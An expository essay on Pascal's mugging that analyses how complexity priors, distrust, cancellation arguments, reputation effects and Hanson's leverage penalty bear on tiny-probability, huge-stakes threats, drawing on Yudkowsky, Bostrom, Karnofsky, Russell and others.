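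Suppose the mugger tosses a coin a million times, reads the result as a binary number n, and threatens to kill n people. The number is about 10^301,030, and reading its roughly 301,030 decimal digits aloud at three a second would take about 28 hours. It almost certainly has no description much shorter than a million bits.

Before the stranger speaks, the complexity penalty is large enough to prevent any difficulty. The weight of n is slightly below 2^(−1,000,000), which roughly cancels the size of n, and the powers add another 332 bits to the penalty. The expected number of deaths from this particular threat is therefore less than 10^(−100).

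Once the stranger has stated the number, its million bits no longer count against him. A liar had only about one chance in 2^1,000,000 of naming exactly this number, which cancels the complexity penalty and returns the odds to about 10^(−100). Multiplying by n gives about 10^300,930 expected deaths. According to the comments on *Pascal's mugging and Bayes*, the prior for a random number is extremely low, but so is the chance that the mugger names exactly that number, so the probability "goes way up".

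Yudkowsky's rule that the stakes need at least two exponentiations to outgrow the penalty therefore holds only before anyone names the number. Each extra bit the mugger reads aloud doubles the number of people he threatens and leaves the odds unchanged. If his powers take 332 bits to describe, about 333 random bits are enough to bring the expected deaths to about one. If they take a million bits, he has to read out about a million, which takes time but doesn't require up-arrow notation.

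Suspicion is less useful here than it was for 3↑↑↑3. Liars can favour some numbers, but the probabilities that they name each number add up to at most 1. So of the 2^999,999 numbers that are exactly a million bits long, at least 99.9 percent must have less than a thousand times the average probability. Even at a thousand times the average, the odds after the statement are around 10^(−103), if we ignore the few dozen bits that mark where the number ends. The example therefore needs no special assumption about how liars choose their numbers, as long as the mugger picks his by flipping a coin.

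The table uses 332 bits for the powers throughout and gives the expected number of deaths from the particular threat. The last column assumes liars have singled out that number, which they can do for a googol but not for most million-bit numbers.

| Number threatened | Before he speaks | After, if liars follow the prior | After, if liars name it one time in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Googol, in 84 bits | 6 × 10^(−26) | About 1 | 6 × 10^(−25) |
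| Random million-bit number | Less than 10^(−100) | About 10^300,930 | Less than 10^(−100) |
| 3↑↑↑3, in 52 bits | Still a tower of some 7.6 trillion levels | The same | The same |

When the number is a googol, suspicion is enough to keep the threat negligible, because people who invent a large number are far more likely to say "a googol" than its weight of 2^(−84) suggests. This works because the penalties for the mugger's claimed powers and for the number together already offset a googol before the mugger spoke.

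*Pascal's mugging and Bayes* recommends a prior that decreases steadily as n grows, which seems safer than the algorithmic one. Its weights have to fall faster than 1/n, so it would give 3↑↑↑3 a weight below 1 in 3↑↑↑3, and a factor of a few billion for being asked could not offset that. But that factor reflects the chance of hearing any threat of this kind. The chance of hearing one with exactly this million-bit number is smaller by a factor of about 2^1,000,000, so the statement can raise the prior by that additional factor.

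Suppose the weight of n is proportional to 1/(n × (log2 n)²), which falls faster than 1/n. For the million-bit number, this is about a trillion times smaller than 1/n. The statement cancels the factor 1/n and leaves only the trillionfold reduction, so the expected number of deaths is still about 10^300,918. To keep that expectation small when the mugger reads out a random number, the prior must fall roughly as fast as 1/n². One factor of 1/n then offsets the evidence in the mugger's words, and the other offsets the number of people he threatens.

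### What the derivation assumes

The agent's prior must give some weight to strangers who have the powers and announce the true number. Solomonoff's prior does, since a program can describe such a stranger. A system that considers only a restricted set of hypotheses might give them none, and then no statement could raise the probability above zero. The weight can be small. If only one in a million strangers with the powers would announce the true number, the odds in the 332-bit example fall from 10^(−100) to 10^(−106).

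The cancellation does not require the agent to know K(n), which no program can compute. If the mugger reads out a million binary digits of π, an agent that fails to recognise them will overestimate the number's complexity. But if the agent makes the same error for honest strangers and liars, the error also cancels.

The agent must also decode the words correctly. Neth notes that predictions depend on how one encodes a real situation as a string of bits, as well as on the prior. The encoding has to connect certain sounds with a certain number, which people sometimes get wrong. Yudkowsky has several times seen someone on the internet mistake an up-arrow number from one of these thought experiments for about a billion. An agent certain of this reading would ignore the mugger at odds of 10^(−100).

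An agent that is unsure what the stranger's statement means is much less protected than one that confidently misreads it. Suppose the unsure agent thinks that "three, three up-arrows, three" means a billion with probability 999/1000 and 3↑↑↑3 with probability 1/1000. The second reading still contributes one thousandth of 3↑↑↑3, multiplied by the odds, which is more than enough to outweigh five dollars.

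## Whether distrust, opposite outcomes or exploitation defeat the offer

Distrust, opposite outcomes and exploitation justify refusing the mugger, for an agent with an algorithmic prior and unbounded utility, only if they shrink the expected loss about as fast as the mugger can increase it. Most people who hear about the mugging think the agent's mistake is to take the stranger seriously at all. They say that nobody should trust such an enormous claim, and that the stranger might kill the people after taking the money or tell his friends who pays. These are good reasons for a person to keep five dollars.

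### Larger promises and smaller credences

In Bostrom's dialogue, also called *Pascal's Mugging*, an unarmed mugger offers to take Pascal's wallet and come back the next day with more money than it contains. Pascal gives him perhaps one chance in 1,000 of returning with 100 livres, and a much lower chance of returning with 20,000. The mugger then claims magic powers and asks how likely he is to keep any promise, however generous. He names his reward only after Pascal answers "one in ten quadrillion". The reward is a quintillion days of happy life, which makes the offer worth 100 days in expectation.

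Baumann (2009), in *Counting on numbers*, compares Pascal's exchange with the mugger to a game in which two players each name a number and the higher number wins, so neither wants to go first. In a second version, the first player names n, the second names m, and the second wins if m × 1/n is greater than 1. This is the same game, because the product exceeds 1 exactly when m exceeds n. Pascal lost because he named his probability (1/n) before he heard the reward (m). If he had waited, he could have given a larger promise a smaller probability. Baumann notes that Bostrom's Pascal had already reasoned this way about the livres, and the mugger did not object.

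When the mugger offers money, a larger promise is less likely to be kept, because a man in an alley is unlikely to own 20,000 livres. *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* (2010), a LessWrong post, objects that magic is different. The mugger would use the same power to deliver a thousand days or a quintillion, so the size of the promise matters less than whether he has that power. This agrees with the calculation for the algorithmic prior, in which describing the stranger's powers takes M bits whatever number he names.

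Waiting for the mugger's number doesn't help an agent whose prior is fixed. The prior and Bayes' rule already determine its probability for every possible promise, so in Baumann's game it has in effect gone first. The mugger only has to find a number that gives a large product when multiplied by the agent's probability for that promise.

Perhaps a better function would leave him no such number. Hiller and Hasan (2023), in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, continue Bostrom's dialogue and let Pascal try one. He gives a promise of x days of bliss the probability

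1 / (10^6 × (x + 1,000))

A promise of a single day then has about one chance in a billion of being kept, and no promise is worth more than a millionth of a day. The mugger then introduces his boss, who says that whenever the mugger offers x days, 2^x colleagues are silently offering the same. Pascal had guessed that the mugger would promise x days with probability 1/2^x. The number of colleagues cancels that factor, so each possible x adds x / (10^6 × (x + 1,000)) days to the expected value. These terms approach one millionth instead of zero, so their sum is infinite. Pascal thinks the boss's story has only one chance in a quintillion of being true, but the expected value is still infinite after multiplying by that probability.

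He can escape by putting 2^x in the denominator as well. In effect, his rule then applies to the total at stake, however the muggers divide it among themselves. But he admits that he chose the new function only because the old one would have made him hand over his wallet.

### Hume, Price and the lottery

Philosophers debated how far to trust improbable reports long before algorithmic priors existed. In "Of Miracles" (1748), David Hume held that testimony can establish a miracle only if its falsehood would be more miraculous than the event itself. He thought no report had passed this test, because people often lie and make mistakes.

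Richard Price, the minister who had published Thomas Bayes's work on probability after Bayes died, replied in 1767 that we constantly believe reports of very improbable things. When a newspaper prints the winning number in a lottery, its readers accept it, even though the odds against that number were far greater than the odds against a misprint. Laplace later made the same point with exact figures in his ticket example.

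Hume's caution applies to the mugger's claim to have powers, and Price's example applies to the number he names. But Hume's test is only whether the report is more likely to be true than false, and the mugger's argument can still succeed if the report is 10^100 times more likely to be false.

Distrust alone defeats the mugger only if the probability that he is telling the truth falls at least as fast as 1/n. Under the algorithmic prior, it cannot fall this fast for numbers with short definitions, because the probability after his statement is never far below the prior if an honest stranger would have said the same thing. Nor can it keep pace with any computable function s(n) that shrinks to zero more slowly, even one as slow as 1/log2(log2 n). For each k, let n_k be the first number with s(n_k) ≤ 2^(−k). A short program can find n_k, so its weight is at least c/k² for some fixed c, just as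 in the proof that expected utility diverges. The ratio of c/k² to 2^(−k) grows without limit as k grows, so the mugger can always find numbers for which his credibility stays far above s(n).

Even an extremely steep fall in probability would not defeat the offer if it stopped short of 1/n. In the comments on Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Mugging*, one reader argues that a stranger with real powers would exaggerate them and ask for ten dollars, and that a number too large to check is bluster. Another replies that a probability of only 1/√(3↑↑↑3) is still more than enough. Multiplying it by 3↑↑↑3 deaths leaves √(3↑↑↑3) expected deaths, which has half as many digits as the original number. If the stranger has exaggerated a hundredfold, the expected number of deaths is only two digits shorter.

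One can simply adopt a prior that falls fast enough. Gwern Branwen's *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* proposes a linear one, in which the probability falls in proportion to the size of the claim, so that the losses have a limit. This works against a single offer for the reason that Pascal's first function did. However, it replaces the algorithmic prior, and the replacement needs a justification besides the wish to keep one's money. (Robin Hanson suggested one, based on how few people can be in a position to affect so many others.)

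### The stranger who kills if he gets the money

Hume thought that the miracles of rival religions count against one another, since at most one of the religions can be right. Many readers answer the mugger similarly. He says he will kill the people if the agent refuses, but they reply that he might instead kill them if it pays, and that these two possibilities cancel.

One of Yudkowsky's commenters points out that typing "QWERTYUIOP" might also cause endless suffering in some world outside the simulation. He types it anyway, because he knows of nothing that makes this outcome more likely than its opposite.

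Imagining an opposite outcome is not enough to defeat the offer, though. *Does this solve Pascal's Muggings?*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the example of an armed robber. He might be planning to shoot only those who hand over their wallets, but people sensibly hand them over because they think it lowers their chance of being shot.

Yudkowsky replies to the cancellation argument that if the probabilities don't cancel exactly, the tiny difference left over will dominate the decision. If five dollars could otherwise do a thousandth of a life's worth of good, the probabilities of n deaths after paying and after refusing must differ by less than 1/(1,000 × n) to prevent this. For 3↑↑4 people, they have to agree to about 3.6 trillion decimal places. For 3↑↑↑3 people, the number of decimal places is about half the value of a tower of threes one level shorter than 3↑↑↑3.

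The algorithmic prior provides no such balance. Reversing the stranger's decision at the end of a program for a world in which he does what he says makes the program only slightly longer, so the two worlds have similar weights. If the reversal adds three bits and the honest stranger has a probability of 10^(−100), the stranger who does the opposite has one eighth of that probability, and subtracting it removes only an eighth of the threat. If the two probabilities instead differed by only one part in a trillion, the net probability would be 10^(−112), and the threat against 3↑↑↑3 people would be practically as large.

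Which of the two is larger is a separate question. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post picks paying, because the mugger said so and people keep their word more often than chance would predict. Someone else objects that the mugger claims to be no ordinary person, so what we know about people may not apply to him. The reply in the commenter's defence is that the correlation would then be weaker but still above zero, which is enough. It is reasonable to guess that a program with one rule for all speakers is shorter than one that adds an exception for this stranger, but which is shorter depends on the universal machine. So the fact that the two don't cancel doesn't prove that the agent will pay.

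Hiller and Hasan count the mugger's request as evidence against him, as did the reader who thought that someone with such powers wouldn't ask for spare change. Even if they are right, this evidence cannot make him as likely to kill the people after a payment as after a refusal. He needs the powers in either case, so the evidence lowers both probabilities by the same factor.

Hiller and Hasan's main argument is subtler. They think the mugger tricks Pascal by drawing his attention to remote rewards on one side of the choice and leaving those on the other side out of the calculation. The next person in the alley might give Pascal the same quintillion days for refusing. Hiller and Hasan call an outcome "decision-theoretically salient" once an agent has included it in the calculation. When a remote possibility becomes salient, they say, the agent may ignore it if an equally good and probable one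 exists on the other side. The agent can also match a whole series of possibilities with another series, one by one.

They claim only that Pascal has no reason to think either side is better, not that the probabilities are objectively equal. They concede in their dialogue that if he had such a reason, perhaps he should take the offer.

This is an attractive account of how people should think, but an algorithmic prior gives each hypothesis a definite weight, whether or not anyone has a reason to prefer it. Nobody can compute those weights exactly, and a computer that approximates them for two opposite hypotheses will almost certainly get different numbers. To get Hiller and Hasan's result, we would have to add a rule that treats nearly equal probabilities as equal. They would not want simply to round away small differences, because they think small risks often count. For example, each car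 journey has a slight chance of making the climate worse and a smaller chance of making it better, and they want drivers to take that difference into account. So the added rule should apply only when the two possibilities are symmetrical, and it must treat the mugger's case as symmetrical despite what the mugger says.

### An estimate with a very large error

Another form of distrust is to treat the mugger's number as a bad measurement. Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell developed this idea in *Why We Can't Take Expected Value Estimates Literally (Even When They're Unbiased)* (2011). He was mainly concerned with donors who multiply several rough guesses and give to whichever charity gets the highest figure.

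He starts with restaurants. Most people would choose one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 stars over one with three reviews averaging 5, although the second has the higher estimate. The website BeerAdvocate accounts for the number of reviews by adding ten imaginary reviews of 3.66 stars, its overall average, to every beer's real ones. A single five-star review gives a beer a rating of 3.78, and a hundred of them give it 4.88.

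For charities and muggers, Karnofsky uses a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. Suppose the values of one's possible actions follow a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so that the unit is the typical spread in the value of ordinary actions. Somebody estimates that an action has value X, and the estimate has a normally distributed error with standard deviation s. Bayes' rule then gives an average of the prior mean and the estimate, each weighted by the inverse of its variance:

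expected value = X / (s² + 1)

Karnofsky sets s equal to X because a mugger's estimate is so rough that the true value could easily be 0 or 2X. The expected value becomes X/(X² + 1), which is slightly less than 1/X. A claim of 10 is worth about 0.1, and a claim of 1,000 is worth about 0.001. The more the mugger claims, the less attention he deserves, which fits Karnofsky's intuitions. He also thinks this shows why multiplying X by 0.0001, on the grounds that the mugger is 99.99 percent likely to be wrong, isn't cautious enough.

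This result assumes that the error grows along with the claim. If s stays at 1, the formula gives X/2, and the mugger wins by naming a larger number. The result also assumes a normal prior, which gives almost no weight to extreme values. According to *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity* (2013), a reply on LessWrong, this prior makes a value ten standard deviations from the mean about 10^(−22) times as likely as the mean itself. A claim of 10 therefore has a penalty of 72 bits. The penalty grows with the square of the value, so it is about 7,200 bits for a claim of 100. For a claim of 3↑↑4, it is more than 3↑↑4 bits, although a lambda-calculus program needs 39 bits to output that number.

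To see how much the thin tail of Karnofsky's prior matters, we can add the hypothesis that the action really has value X and give it a probability of 10^(−100). That probability is about right if the story and the number together take 332 bits. If the estimate has an error of X, it is 1.65 times as likely under this hypothesis as under the normal prior, so the hypothesis adds about 1.65 × 10^(−100) × X to the expected value.

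| Claimed value X | Normal prior, error 1 | Normal prior, error X | Error X, with the extra hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 10^50 | 5 × 10^49 | 10^(−50) | 2.6 × 10^(−50) |
| 10^110 | 5 × 10^109 | 10^(−110) | 1.6 × 10^10 |
| 3↑↑↑3 | Half of 3↑↑↑3 | 1 divided by 3↑↑↑3 | Still a tower of some 7.6 trillion levels |

With the extra hypothesis, the expected value still falls as the claims grow, as Karnofsky wants, until X reaches about 10^50. Then it starts to rise. Treating the estimate as noisy hardly affects this, because even a very noisy estimate of X is slightly more likely when X is the true value.

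Karnofsky says his argument also works with a log-normal prior, in which the logarithm of the value follows a bell curve. This prior has a thicker tail, but if the logarithm has a standard deviation of 1 in natural units, the penalty for a googol is still about 38,000 bits, compared with 84 bits in the lambda calculus. The result again depends on how rough the estimate is. If the logarithm of the estimate has a fixed error of 1, the expected value grows roughly as the square root of the claim.

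The LessWrong reply has a simpler example, about a centre that wants to invent "metawidgets". The return on a donation is 0 with probability 0.4999, 1 with probability 0.5, and 100 with probability 0.0001. The large return contributes 0.01 to the expected value, compared with 0.5 from the modest one. An analysis then reports that the return is 100. The analysis is right half the time and otherwise picks one of the three answers at random. Its report makes the large return four times as likely relative to the others, but the large return still contributes less to the expected value than the modest one, by a ratio of 4 to 50. This supports Karnofsky. But if the large return is a million instead of 100, with the same probability, it outweighs the modest one by 800 to 1 after the analysis.

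Karnofsky wants to base his prior on life experience, which can show what ordinary actions usually achieve but provides very little evidence about the far tail. Someone who has watched a million actions turn out unremarkably has good evidence that fewer than one in 100,000 has enormous effects, but no comparable evidence that the figure is below one in 10^100. Probabilities that small come from extrapolating along the normal curve. *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity* reports Yudkowsky's objection to one of Karnofsky's graphs, which shows a prior centred on 0 and a precise estimate of 10, with the two curves barely overlapping. If the prior were right, such a surprise would almost never happen, so when it does happen, it is a strong reason to doubt the prior.

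None of this makes Karnofsky's advice about charities bad. He says he trusts his intuitions more than his formal framework, and he recommends looking for several independent lines of evidence. His formula defeats the mugger for anyone who has a normal prior and lets the error grow with the claim. An agent with an algorithmic prior doesn't have a normal one, and calling the mugger's estimate rough doesn't change its prior.

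### Muggers who learn who pays

Another objection is that paying would invite more threats. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post says that if tiny threats can dominate his decisions, anyone can "yank my chain" by naming a big enough number, and that word will get around. The agent should therefore decide in advance to refuse, and make sure everyone knows.

This works against ordinary fraudsters. A powerless mugger has no reason to approach someone who never pays, so the agent keeps its money and time. But the agent can't save more than it owns. An agent with a million dollars can lose it in 200,000 muggings of five dollars each. If each five dollars lost means a thousandth of a life lost, the total is 200 lives. In the earlier example of a million-bit number, the expected deaths from refusing once were about 10^300,930.

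A reputation for refusing would be worth more if it also deterred strangers with real powers. Suppose that in the very improbable worlds where such strangers exist, an agent with 1,000 dollars and a habit of paying receives 1,000 genuine threats. It can afford to pay 200 times, so 800 threats go unmet. An agent known to refuse receives only one threat and leaves it unmet. If every threat concerns the same number of people, refusing saves far more lives, an advantage as enormous as the one that paying seemed to have. But if the paying agent receives only 150 threats, it can meet them all, and refusing leaves one more threat unmet than paying does.

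The prior gives weight to worlds of both kinds. It also gives weight to strangers who threaten everyone they meet, whatever they have heard, and some of these use one more arrow. So the policy argument still requires comparing tiny probabilities of enormous outcomes. If the stranger promises a reward rather than threatening harm, as in Bostrom's version, there is no harm to deter, and refusing saves the wallet but gives up any chance of the reward.

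Russell (2022), in *Planning for Pascal's Mugging*, asks whether planning ahead helps for another reason. In his sequel, Pascal has lost his wallet, and his friend Arnauld warns him that a local gang preys on people like him. Pascal agrees to choose a plan now and stick to it. But planning alone changes nothing, because if he expects to update his probabilities correctly, the plan with the highest expected utility is to accept every offer that will have a positive expected value when he hears it.

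Arnauld points out that Pascal may get the probabilities wrong. Suppose half of all muggers have one chance in 10^16 of being honest and half have one in 10^20, and Pascal guesses at random which kind he has met. The average probability is about 5 × 10^(−17), whatever he guesses. The wallet is worth one day of happy life, and each mugger offers enough days to make the deal look worth 1.5 days by Pascal's guess. If Pascal guesses the higher probability, the offer is 1.5 × 10^16 days, which is really worth 0.75 days, so he should plan to refuse. If he guesses the lower one, the offer is 1.5 × 10^20 days, which is really worth about 7,500 days, so he should plan to accept. He would then be refusing the muggers he thinks more honest and giving his wallet to those he thinks less honest.

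Pascal objects that if his guesses are worthless, he should ignore them and use the average. Arnauld grants this for the simple case. But real people can judge honesty a little, so they should adjust their probabilities somewhat, though they may misjudge how much.

In Russell's more realistic model, errors are equally likely to be an order of magnitude too high or too low. Such errors still raise the average, because the mean of 10^(−16), 10^(−15) and 10^(−14) is about 3.7 × 10^(−15), well above the middle value. Pascal should therefore shrink surprisingly high estimates and raise surprisingly low ones. Russell reports that, with the particular spreads he chooses, an estimate of 10^(−10) should shrink by a factor of about 5,000. (The model as he states it seems to give a factor of only about nine, but the direction is the same.)

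The correction is always finite, which matters more than its size. A factor of 5,000 is enough to reject a mugger's offer that looks worth 100 wallets, but not one that looks worth a million. Russell concludes that allowing for mistakes changes how large the stakes must be, but that some stakes are still large enough. He thinks the correction is more useful to philanthropists comparing a well-understood programme, such as mosquito nets, with a very speculative one, because nobody in that case keeps raising the offer until it succeeds.

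### Being mugged when nobody is there

A policy of refusing muggers also doesn't address enormous stakes that no mugger mentions. *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (Balfour 2021) moves the story to a present-day pub, where a stranger asks a descendant of Pascal to buy him a pint. The stranger says that a secret organisation is preparing a plague that would wipe out humanity, and that the brewery also makes the only vaccine but needs another two pounds to pay its electricity bill. The descendant gives the plague one chance in a billion and the rest of the story one in a million, so the whole story has one chance in 10^15. If humanity survives, about 10^16 people could still live on Earth, so the pint saves ten lives in expectation. He then remembers that humanity has, he thinks, a 99 percent chance of going extinct later anyway. This reduces the figure to a tenth of a life, or 2,000 days if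 a life lasts 20,000 (the dialogue gives 200 days, apparently by mistake), and he buys the pint.

A modest complexity penalty of about 53 bits would offset these stakes, though not stakes of 3↑↑↑3. Balfour's Pascal pays because he assigns ordinary probabilities to the story. Someone who found it a thousand times less likely would value the pint at two days.

The mugger warns Pascal that possible effects on humanity's future will now dictate his choices at every moment of his life. If he is choosing between two shops, the road to one of them might take him past a diplomatic building, where he could crash into an envoy who was about to prevent a nuclear war. Pascal answers with the cancellation argument. The shop on that road uses calming blue packaging, while the other uses a fierce orange. His custom would help keep the blue shop open, and its packaging might calm some future leader who shops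 there and prevent a rash decision. The mugger replies that having a story for each shop doesn't make the two risks equal, and that even the smallest difference is enough to decide where Pascal should shop.

Hiller and Hasan reject Balfour's conclusion because they think at least some of these risks are symmetrical. Their view seems more sensible for a person choosing a shop, since neither story gives any real evidence about which road is safer. It doesn't help an agent with an algorithmic prior, which has the same trouble choosing a shop as it had with the sandwich. Refusing to deal with strangers won't remove the programs in which 3↑↑↑3 deaths depend on where the agent shops, and the weights of those programs are no more likely to balance exactly than the weights for and against the mugger.

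## Penalising hypotheses in which one person affects many

Like the mugger's story, every program in which 3↑↑↑3 lives depend on where the agent shops gives one person control over an enormous number of others. Very few people can ever be in that position. The economist Robin Hanson suggested using this fact in October 2007, in a comment on Yudkowsky's original post two days after it appeared. Other readers wanted to give a low prior to worlds in which many people get hurt. Hanson thought it might be more promising to assume that events in such worlds have little to do with what any random person claims to be able to cause.

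Yudkowsky later called this idea a leverage penalty, and in *Pascal’s Muggle* he worked out what it would do to an agent's beliefs.

### Counting who decides for whom

Suppose each person's fate turns on at most ten decisions, and at most ten people have a hand in each decision. At most 100 people then help to decide any one person's fate. In a world of N people, there are at most 100 × N pairs consisting of a decider and someone whose fate they decide. Anyone who decides the fate of X people belongs to X of these pairs, so there can be at most 100 × N / X such people. Therefore

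P(a random person decides the fate of X others) ≤ 100/X

The limit does not depend on the size of the world. Yudkowsky thinks an agent should respect this limit before looking at any evidence, when for all it knows it could be anybody. He also states the limit for causal nodes, the points in a network of causes and effects, so that it doesn't depend on what counts as a person. Both versions cover only finite worlds.

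The penalty applies to the agent's position and doesn't change the prior probability of the world itself. An agent can give a universe of 3↑↑↑3 people whatever probability that universe's complexity allows, but it shouldn't expect to be the person whose five dollars determine what happens to all the others.

De Blanc's theorem does not cover such a prior, because the penalty depends on how many people a program contains, and in general we can't know that without running it. Avoiding the theorem this way needs a justification other than the size of the stakes, and Hanson's count provides one.

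### When the sky opens

In *Pascal's Muggle*, a mugger offers to save a googolplex lives for five dollars, and the agent replies that its chance of being able to do so much good is about one in a googolplex. The mugger's clothes then turn into black robes full of tiny galaxies. A gap edged with blue fire opens in the sky and shows him sitting at a keyboard, and people in the next street scream, but the agent still refuses to pay. The title refers to the Muggles of the Harry Potter books, who have no magic and usually fail to notice it.

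The agent's refusal follows from Bayes' rule. Raising a prior of one in a googolplex to even odds takes about 3.3 × 10^100 bits of evidence. Yudkowsky assumes that a human receives at most a megabit of sensory data per second for a century, with at least a one-in-a-trillion chance of error in each bit, and concludes that no human could receive evidence with a likelihood ratio above 10^(10^26). His figures multiply out to only about 10^(4 × 10^16), so his limit is much higher than it needs to be. Long before the evidence reaches that limit, the agent should suspect that its neurons have rearranged themselves by chance and are producing false evidence. It can believe that the mugger has magic powers, but not that he will use them to save a googolplex people at the agent's request.

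The same prior can also lead the agent to reject well-supported physics. A few days later, a colleague shows the agent simple equations that explain dark energy and fit petabytes of telescope data. The agent calculates that if the equations are right, our descendants could use dark energy to run computations and create about a googolplex people. A war today could prevent those people from existing, so everyone now alive has some influence over whether they exist. The agent puts each person's share of that influence at one part in ten trillion or more, and dividing a googolplex by ten trillion makes no practical difference. It therefore concludes that the equations must be wrong.

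### The future of Earth

The penalty is much easier to overcome when the stakes are no larger than the known universe. Yudkowsky supposes that there are no aliens and that the galaxies we can reach could support about 10^80 centuries of life, a figure he simply copies from the number of atoms. About 10^11 humans have lived, for a century or so at most. If they share responsibility for the whole future, and each future life turns on at most ten decisions of that size, the prior probability of being one of them is about

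10^11 × 10 / 10^80 = 10^(−68)

This is equivalent to 226 bits, and Yudkowsky estimates that the eyes supply about a megabit per second. The evidence has to be specific to people on Earth, and ordinary experience is specific to them. Only 10^11 of the 10^80 centuries of life plausibly include what someone sees when looking around a room, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 10^69.

Suppose someone also hopes to be among the 10,000 people who do most to prevent a catastrophe that would end this future. That reduces the prior by another factor of ten million, or 23 bits. Almost all the improbability therefore comes from the person being on Earth at all, which nobody seriously doubts. If 10^20 simulated people have the same experiences for every real one, the person's expected influence is smaller, though it may still be large.

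Yudkowsky warns that people can become Muggles at far less extreme odds. Someone might accept that only one in a million people who think they are important are right. Twenty bits of evidence should be enough to overcome those odds, but this person dismisses every sign of being an exception because a deluded person would see it too.

When the stakes are 3↑↑↑3 lives, no experience is specific enough to show that the agent really decides everyone's fate. Suppose one person in 10^(10^26) hallucinates the opening in the sky. A world of 3↑↑↑3 people then contains 3↑↑↑3 / 10^(10^26) people who hallucinate it, and at most about a hundred who really have that power. Even if the mugger is right about the population, nearly everyone who sees what the agent sees would be wrong to think they had it.

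### Paying for evidence

Yudkowsky realised only later that an agent with this prior need not ignore the sky. Suppose the spectacle is a billion times as likely if the mugger is honest as if he isn't. Multiplying the prior, the likelihood ratio and the number of lives gives

(1 / 3↑↑↑3) × 10^9 × 3↑↑↑3 = 10^9 expected lives

The agent still thinks the mugger is almost certainly lying, but it hands over the five dollars. It would do the same if he had promised to save 3↑↑↑4 people, because the number cancels out. A mugger can no longer improve his offer by naming a larger number, so he has to produce better evidence.

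This is an improvement over an agent that any stranger can control by adding a few more arrows to the number they claim. Yudkowsky nevertheless finds the reasoning "a bit suspicious", because the agent would pay while claiming that its chance of doing any good is only 10^9 in 3↑↑↑3.

### Why leverage needs complexity as well

With a prior of exactly 1/n, an offer to save n lives is worth one expected life before the mugger has shown any evidence, which is already a bargain at five dollars. In Yudkowsky's dialogue, the agent haggles and offers a penny for 3↑↑↑3/500 lives, the same number of lives per dollar. The mugger is now 500 times more likely to deliver, so the penny still buys one expected life.

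The sum over all outcomes still diverges. If there is a 1/n chance of saving n lives for every n, each n adds 1 to the expected utility. The fractions 1/n also add up to infinity, so they can't be the probabilities of separate outcomes. Yudkowsky therefore combines the leverage penalty with the complexity penalty and says that "the whole thing should converge".

Hanson's count shows why it does. A world of N people contains at most 100 × N pairs, so a random inhabitant decides the fate of 100 others on average, at most. If we weight each finite world by its complexity, we get

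expected number of lives that depend on the agent ≤ Σ 2^(−K(world)) × 100 ≤ 100

By Bayes' rule, an observation with prior probability q can raise this expectation to at most 100/q, so the expectation remains finite however surprising the observation is.

The combined penalty also works against the mugger who reads out a random million-bit number. Hearing the number cancels the penalty for its complexity, but the leverage penalty remains. If the mugger's powers take 332 bits to describe, the expected number of deaths after he speaks is at most about 10^(−98), whatever number he names.

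With those 332 bits included, even a billion-to-one surprise in the sky raises the expectation only to about 10^(−89). An agent that values five dollars at a thousandth of a life would pay only if the likelihood ratio were at least about 10^95, or 316 bits of evidence. In Yudkowsky's example, the agent pays so readily because the calculation leaves out the complexity of the mugger's powers.

The convergence covers only the lives that depend on the agent. A world of n people in which the agent has no influence keeps its full weight, so the expected number of people in existence is still infinite. Yudkowsky describes a picture in which the total value converges too. In it, every possible world really exists and has an amount of "magical reality fluid" that depends on its complexity and is divided among its causal nodes. In a world of 3↑↑↑3 nodes, each node gets 1/3↑↑↑3 of that world's fluid.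 He chose the silly name to show how confused he was, though he notes that probabilities in quantum mechanics might work in a similar way.

### Seeing evidence and imagining it

In another of the post's dialogues, Yudkowsky answers the mugger himself. He refuses at first and says this commits him to a probability of about 1/3↑↑↑3. If the sky opened, he would pay and reconsider how he arrived at that figure.

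The mugger tries to exploit Yudkowsky's admission that he would take the offer seriously if he saw the sky open. The mugger argues that no evidence Yudkowsky could receive would have a likelihood ratio above 10^(10^26), so the offer must already have a probability of about 10^(−10^26) or more of being genuine. Multiplying that by 3↑↑↑3 gives an unimaginable number of lives.

Yudkowsky concedes that his answer is logically incoherent, but he thinks this is acceptable for an agent with limited computing power. Someone who accepts a set of axioms can't see everything that follows from them. Such a person might give a theorem X a probability of 50 percent until somebody shows them a lemma Y, which clearly follows from the axioms and implies X. They then give X and Y together 90 percent, which is more than they gave X alone, although a conjunction can't be more probable than either part. Because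 the lemma has shown them what their axioms already implied, they raise X to 91 percent.

He treats a tiny prior in the same way. If he gave something a probability of 10^(−100) and then saw evidence with a likelihood ratio of 10^10, he would ask whether the evidence was weaker than it looked and whether the prior had been a mistake, rather than simply move to 10^(−90). An agent with well-calibrated priors should hardly ever see such surprising evidence.

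Imagining the evidence does not have this effect, he says. Anybody can imagine evidence for anything, and if that were enough to raise a probability, the probabilities of all the hypotheses people can think up would sum to more than 1. For the same reason, he isn't persuaded when the mugger asks whether he could make 3↑↑↑3 statements and be wrong only about once. He admits that he couldn't, but this doesn't help him decide which statements deserve a higher probability.

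Yudkowsky calls this part of the proposal "formally a tad underspecified", which seems to understate the problem. He gives no rule for how surprising an observation must be before the agent reconsiders its prior, or for what the new prior should be. It is also unclear which hypotheses should become more probable. The opening in the sky might make it more credible that the mugger will save 3↑↑↑3 people, but also that he will kill them. If both probabilities rise far above 1/3↑↑↑3, the agent again has to compare two enormous numbers. Yudkowsky first described the whole problem as semi-open and later changed this to "wide-open".

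### Mennen's objections

Alex Mennen criticised the leverage penalty on LessWrong in December 2017. He doubts that anyone really believes the mugger's claim has a probability of 1/3↑↑↑3. Suppose the mugger provides overwhelming evidence of his powers, then adds that if he is telling the truth about the lives, some other surprising claim is also true. If a third party offered good enough odds on that other claim, most people would consider taking the bet. An agent with a leverage prior would see no reason to, because it would still regard the claim about the lives as practically impossible.

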